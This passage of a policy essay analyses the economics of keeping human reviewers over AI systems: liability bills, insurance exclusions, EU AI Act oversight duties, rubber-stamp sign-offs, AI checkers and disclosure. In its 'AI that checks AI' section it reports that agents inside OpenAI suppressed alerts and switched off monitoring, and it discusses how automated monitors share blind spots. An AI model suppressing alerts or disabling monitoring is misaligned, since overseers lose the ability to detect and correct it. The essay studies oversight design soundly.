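Some members of Congress want clearer rules. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). He also argued that existing state law can handle many cases. President Trump and many Republicans oppose new rules because they fear falling behind China. The White House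 instead got AI executives to sign safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

The European Union's updated product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, make a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without proof of fault. They cover harm to people but not lost money, according to *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026), a French news article. But in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability that it had proposed in 2022. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want a liability law, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough.

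Laura, the householder with the spoiled food, would gain little from most of these proposals. If her insurer wrongly refuses a valid claim, it already owes her the money under her policy. The insurer keeps the money because she doesn't know about the mistake, and a new right to sue would not help her discover it.

### Damage too large to pay for

A company cannot pay for damage larger than its assets. Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs an AI agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The company could pay for at most a fifth of that damage, even under strict liability. Overseers who cost $5 million a year and prevent 80% of such disasters would prevent an average of $8 million in damage a year, but they would save the company only $1.6 million of that, so it does better financially without them.

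Heavy borrowing to buy hardware can further weaken the effect of liability where the possible damage is greatest, because debt leaves shareholders with less to lose. Lawmakers could require companies to hold more capital or insurance, but a company would still need an insurer willing to cover such a large loss.

### What insurance changes

A deployer can buy insurance against claims from people it harms. If the premium is the same with or without a reviewer, dropping the review saves the deployer the reviewer's $15 and it bears none of the extra damage, so its effective *b* is zero. If the premium reflects the risk, the insurer charges $15 a case without a reviewer and $3 with one, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. The $12 discount equals what the reviewer saved the deployer before it had insurance, so insurance priced this way doesn't change the review rule.

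Insurance can still improve the decision if the deployer has misjudged the risk. A company that has never had a serious AI failure may underestimate *L*, but an insurer can learn from the failures of all its customers.

Many insurers are now trying to avoid these losses. In January 2026, ISO, a company that writes standard insurance wording, made available three clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Recamara, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, 2026). The clauses apply to injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel. By September, thousands of general liability policies included the exclusion (Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, 2026). Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from professional liability policies, which cover bad advice and similar mistakes (Lucas, *Why your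 clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, 2026).

When an insurance policy excludes losses caused by AI, the deployer bears them, which gives it more reason to check the AI's work. But if the deployer cannot pay, the victim gets nothing. Many policies don't mention AI, so companies may not know who would pay until a court decides. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

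In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun offering cover specifically for AI, designed by the start-up Armilla. Armilla first measures how accurate a customer's AI is, and the policy can pay out if the accuracy later falls. This rewards a company for knowing its error rate, which it can do without a person checking every case.

An insurance company could make human review a condition of cover, much as some require a warehouse to have sprinklers, but there is little public evidence that this is common for AI. Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes ISO's three AI exclusion clauses and mentions no exception for output that a person has checked. A company whose policy has such a clause therefore gets no insurance benefit from keeping its reviewers.

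### Laws that require a person

A legal requirement can keep a reviewer in place even when the review rule favours dropping one. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, training and authority. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

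These duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Companies had asked for more time because the technical standards were late. Because of the delay, some will design their AI systems, and perhaps dismiss their reviewers, before the rules apply.

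The rules will also leave out much ordinary work. The high-risk list includes deciding whom to accept for life and health insurance and what to charge them, but not settling a claim for spoiled food.

Narrower laws already apply in some American states. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, although health insurers may use AI to help. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal personally and use independent judgement.

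Both laws require a human reviewer for refusals but let insurers approve care automatically. The patient bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, so insurers have the least reason to pay for a reviewer there on their own.

### When the signature is a formality

Required oversight can become a formality. Cigna's doctors signed refusals in an average of 1.2 seconds each, which costs 5 cents if a doctor is paid $150 an hour. If an insurer needs a doctor's signature but doesn't have to show that the doctor read anything, it can comply at that cost and catch almost no errors.

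The legal scholar Ben Green made a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies may do harm by making a bad system look acceptable and shifting the blame to the person who signed off. Green would require an agency to present evidence that the proposed oversight works before using the algorithm.

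Lawmakers can respond by regulating the quality of the review. Arizona requires independent judgement, which is harder to provide in 1.2 seconds than a signature. The AI Act mentions automation bias. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Courts can also look at what the human reviewer actually did. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates automatically and supplies to banks. It held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily, even though the bank formally made the final choice. A bank therefore could not remove a customer's legal protection against automated decisions by having an employee merely sign off on the result.

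Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. One person might correct a single output, another might look for patterns across thousands of cases, and a compliance officer might check that both are doing their jobs. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator could apply this standard by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. That would cost more than checking for signatures, and regulators would need access to companies' systems.

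### Customers and bad publicity

A business customer can demand human review in its contract, such as by requiring a named employee to approve each report. The supplier then risks losing the contract if it drops the review. This mainly helps customers who are large enough to negotiate, but Laura has to accept her insurer's standard terms. Contracts can also lower *b*. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client.

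A public failure can harm a company beyond the direct damage. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a 440,000-dollar report to the Australian government, which it had prepared with the help of AI. An academic had found that the report cited works that did not exist. The episode made news around the world, which may have harmed Deloitte more than the refund did.

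To include this in the review rule, let *q* be the chance that an error becomes a public scandal and *S* the cost of the scandal to the deployer. Review then pays if

*R* < *dp*(*bL* + *qS*)

For the insurer that bears half the damage, the reviewer is worthwhile if *qS* is more than $37.50. If a scandal would cost the insurer $1 million, a chance of about 1 in 27,000 that an error causes one is enough. Reputation can therefore be a strong reason to keep a reviewer, even if scandals are rare.

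But *q* is small for mistakes that few people can see, so reputation will protect readers of public reports and passengers in robotaxis better than it protects people who receive a private decision they don't understand.

### AI that checks AI

Software can check work much more cheaply than a person. Suppose an AI checker costs 50 cents a case and catches 60% of the errors, while an employee costs $15 and catches 80% of whatever errors reach them. The table shows the result for an insurer that bears all the damage, leaving out the price of the AI that settles the claims:

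| Who checks each case | Cost of checking per case | Errors that get through per 1,000 cases | Checking plus damage per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 100 | $30.00 |
| An employee | $15.00 | 20 | $21.00 |
| An AI checker | $0.50 | 40 | $12.50 |
| An AI checker, then an employee | $15.50 | 8 | $17.90 |

The AI checker is the cheapest choice. An insurer that would otherwise check nothing lets through 60 fewer errors per 1,000 cases by using it. An insurer that already employs a reviewer would save money by switching, but would let through twice as many errors. The AI checker makes oversight affordable for more companies but also makes human reviewers harder to justify.

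The case for AI checkers is strongest where people are inattentive. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the automatic check blocked most of the commands, while human testers approved most of them. An AI checker also doesn't get tired, so a company can use it on every case.

Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems can share blind spots. Suppose the AI checker in the table misses 40 errors per 1,000 cases. A second checker that made unrelated mistakes would catch 24 of them. But a second copy of the same checker might catch none, and the company would still record that two systems had approved the work.

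*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this warning. It found that models used as judges tended to favour models similar to themselves, and that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Using checkers from different developers may help, but developers often train their models on similar data.

A capable agent might also interfere with an automated checker. According to Boone, Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A company therefore has to keep the checker out of the agent's control, which is less of a concern when the reviewer is a person.

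People still have work to do in such a system. Catalini and colleagues describe a "sandwich" in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. Employees could define what counts as an error, examine cases where the AI systems disagree, and recheck a random sample to find out what the checker misses. Rechecking 1,000 of 100,000 claims at $15 each costs 15 cents per claim when spread over all 100,000. A random sample can miss rare disasters, so a company would still want a person to approve actions that could cause one.

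### Agreed slowdowns

The measures above make reviewers more valuable or AI checks cheaper, but they don't reduce the hardware bills. An agreement among developers to slow down would reduce the fear that a careful company will lose its customers to a faster rival.

However, a developer that owes $10 billion a year under take-or-pay contracts would still owe about $1.2 billion during a six-week pause. If the pause delayed a model it needed to sell, the developer would be under more pressure to earn money afterwards. A longer slowdown might ease the pressure if companies also bought new chips less often, because the old ones would then keep their value for longer.

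Investors may resist a slowdown. In September 2026, shares in AI-related companies fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest developers called for slower progress, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive for these companies to raise money, so a slowdown could add to the financial pressure it is supposed to relieve.

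Rivals who agree to restrict what they sell may also break competition law. Government rules avoid that problem and bind companies that would not join voluntarily. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for compulsory testing, independent assessment and evaluation before release. A large developer can follow such rules at lower cost than a small one can, so OpenAI could gain from them commercially. Republican senators at Hawley's hearing also objected that the United States must not fall behind China, which American rules would not bind.

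### Loans and contracts that allow delays

Changing how companies pay for hardware would address the pressure more directly. A take-or-pay contract could let a developer postpone its payments during a safety pause. If the developer owed $10 billion a year, postponing 60 days of payments would defer about $1.6 billion. The cloud company would charge for taking this risk, and it might have lenders of its own to pay. A developer with weak sales could also invent a safety problem to delay its bills, so an independent evaluator would have to confirm that the pause was necessary.

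Companies could instead borrow less and sell more shares, which have no fixed repayment date. But shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders. If lenders want 8% and shareholders 15%, funding $3 billion of a $10 billion data centre with shares instead of debt would cost up to $210 million more a year. The extra cost would probably be lower, because shares in a company with less debt are less risky. A regulator could set a minimum level of shareholder funding, as bank regulators do, but the rule would also have to cover the landlords and investment funds that own many data centres.

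Neither change would give the developer's customers a reason to keep their reviewers.

### Publishing who checks the AI

Companies could also be required to disclose how they oversee AI. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the costs its products impose on other people. In it, Anthropic would disclose who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti argues that investors need this information too, because AI's productivity gains look larger than they are if nobody counts the cost of checking.

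An oversight ratio is easy to publish but easy to misread, as with NuScale's small reactors. A company could also improve its ratio by giving the title of reviewer to people who do other work. Customers would learn more from the share of cases a person reads, the time spent on each, and the share of planted errors the reviewers catch. These figures would cost more to collect, and an attacker could use them to find where a company's checks are weakest.

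Few companies will volunteer such figures. Seven robotaxi companies refused to tell a senator how often their remote staff intervened. Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Stronger liability could therefore lead companies to measure and publish less, unless the law requires every company to disclose the same figures or gives some protection to companies that report their own failures.
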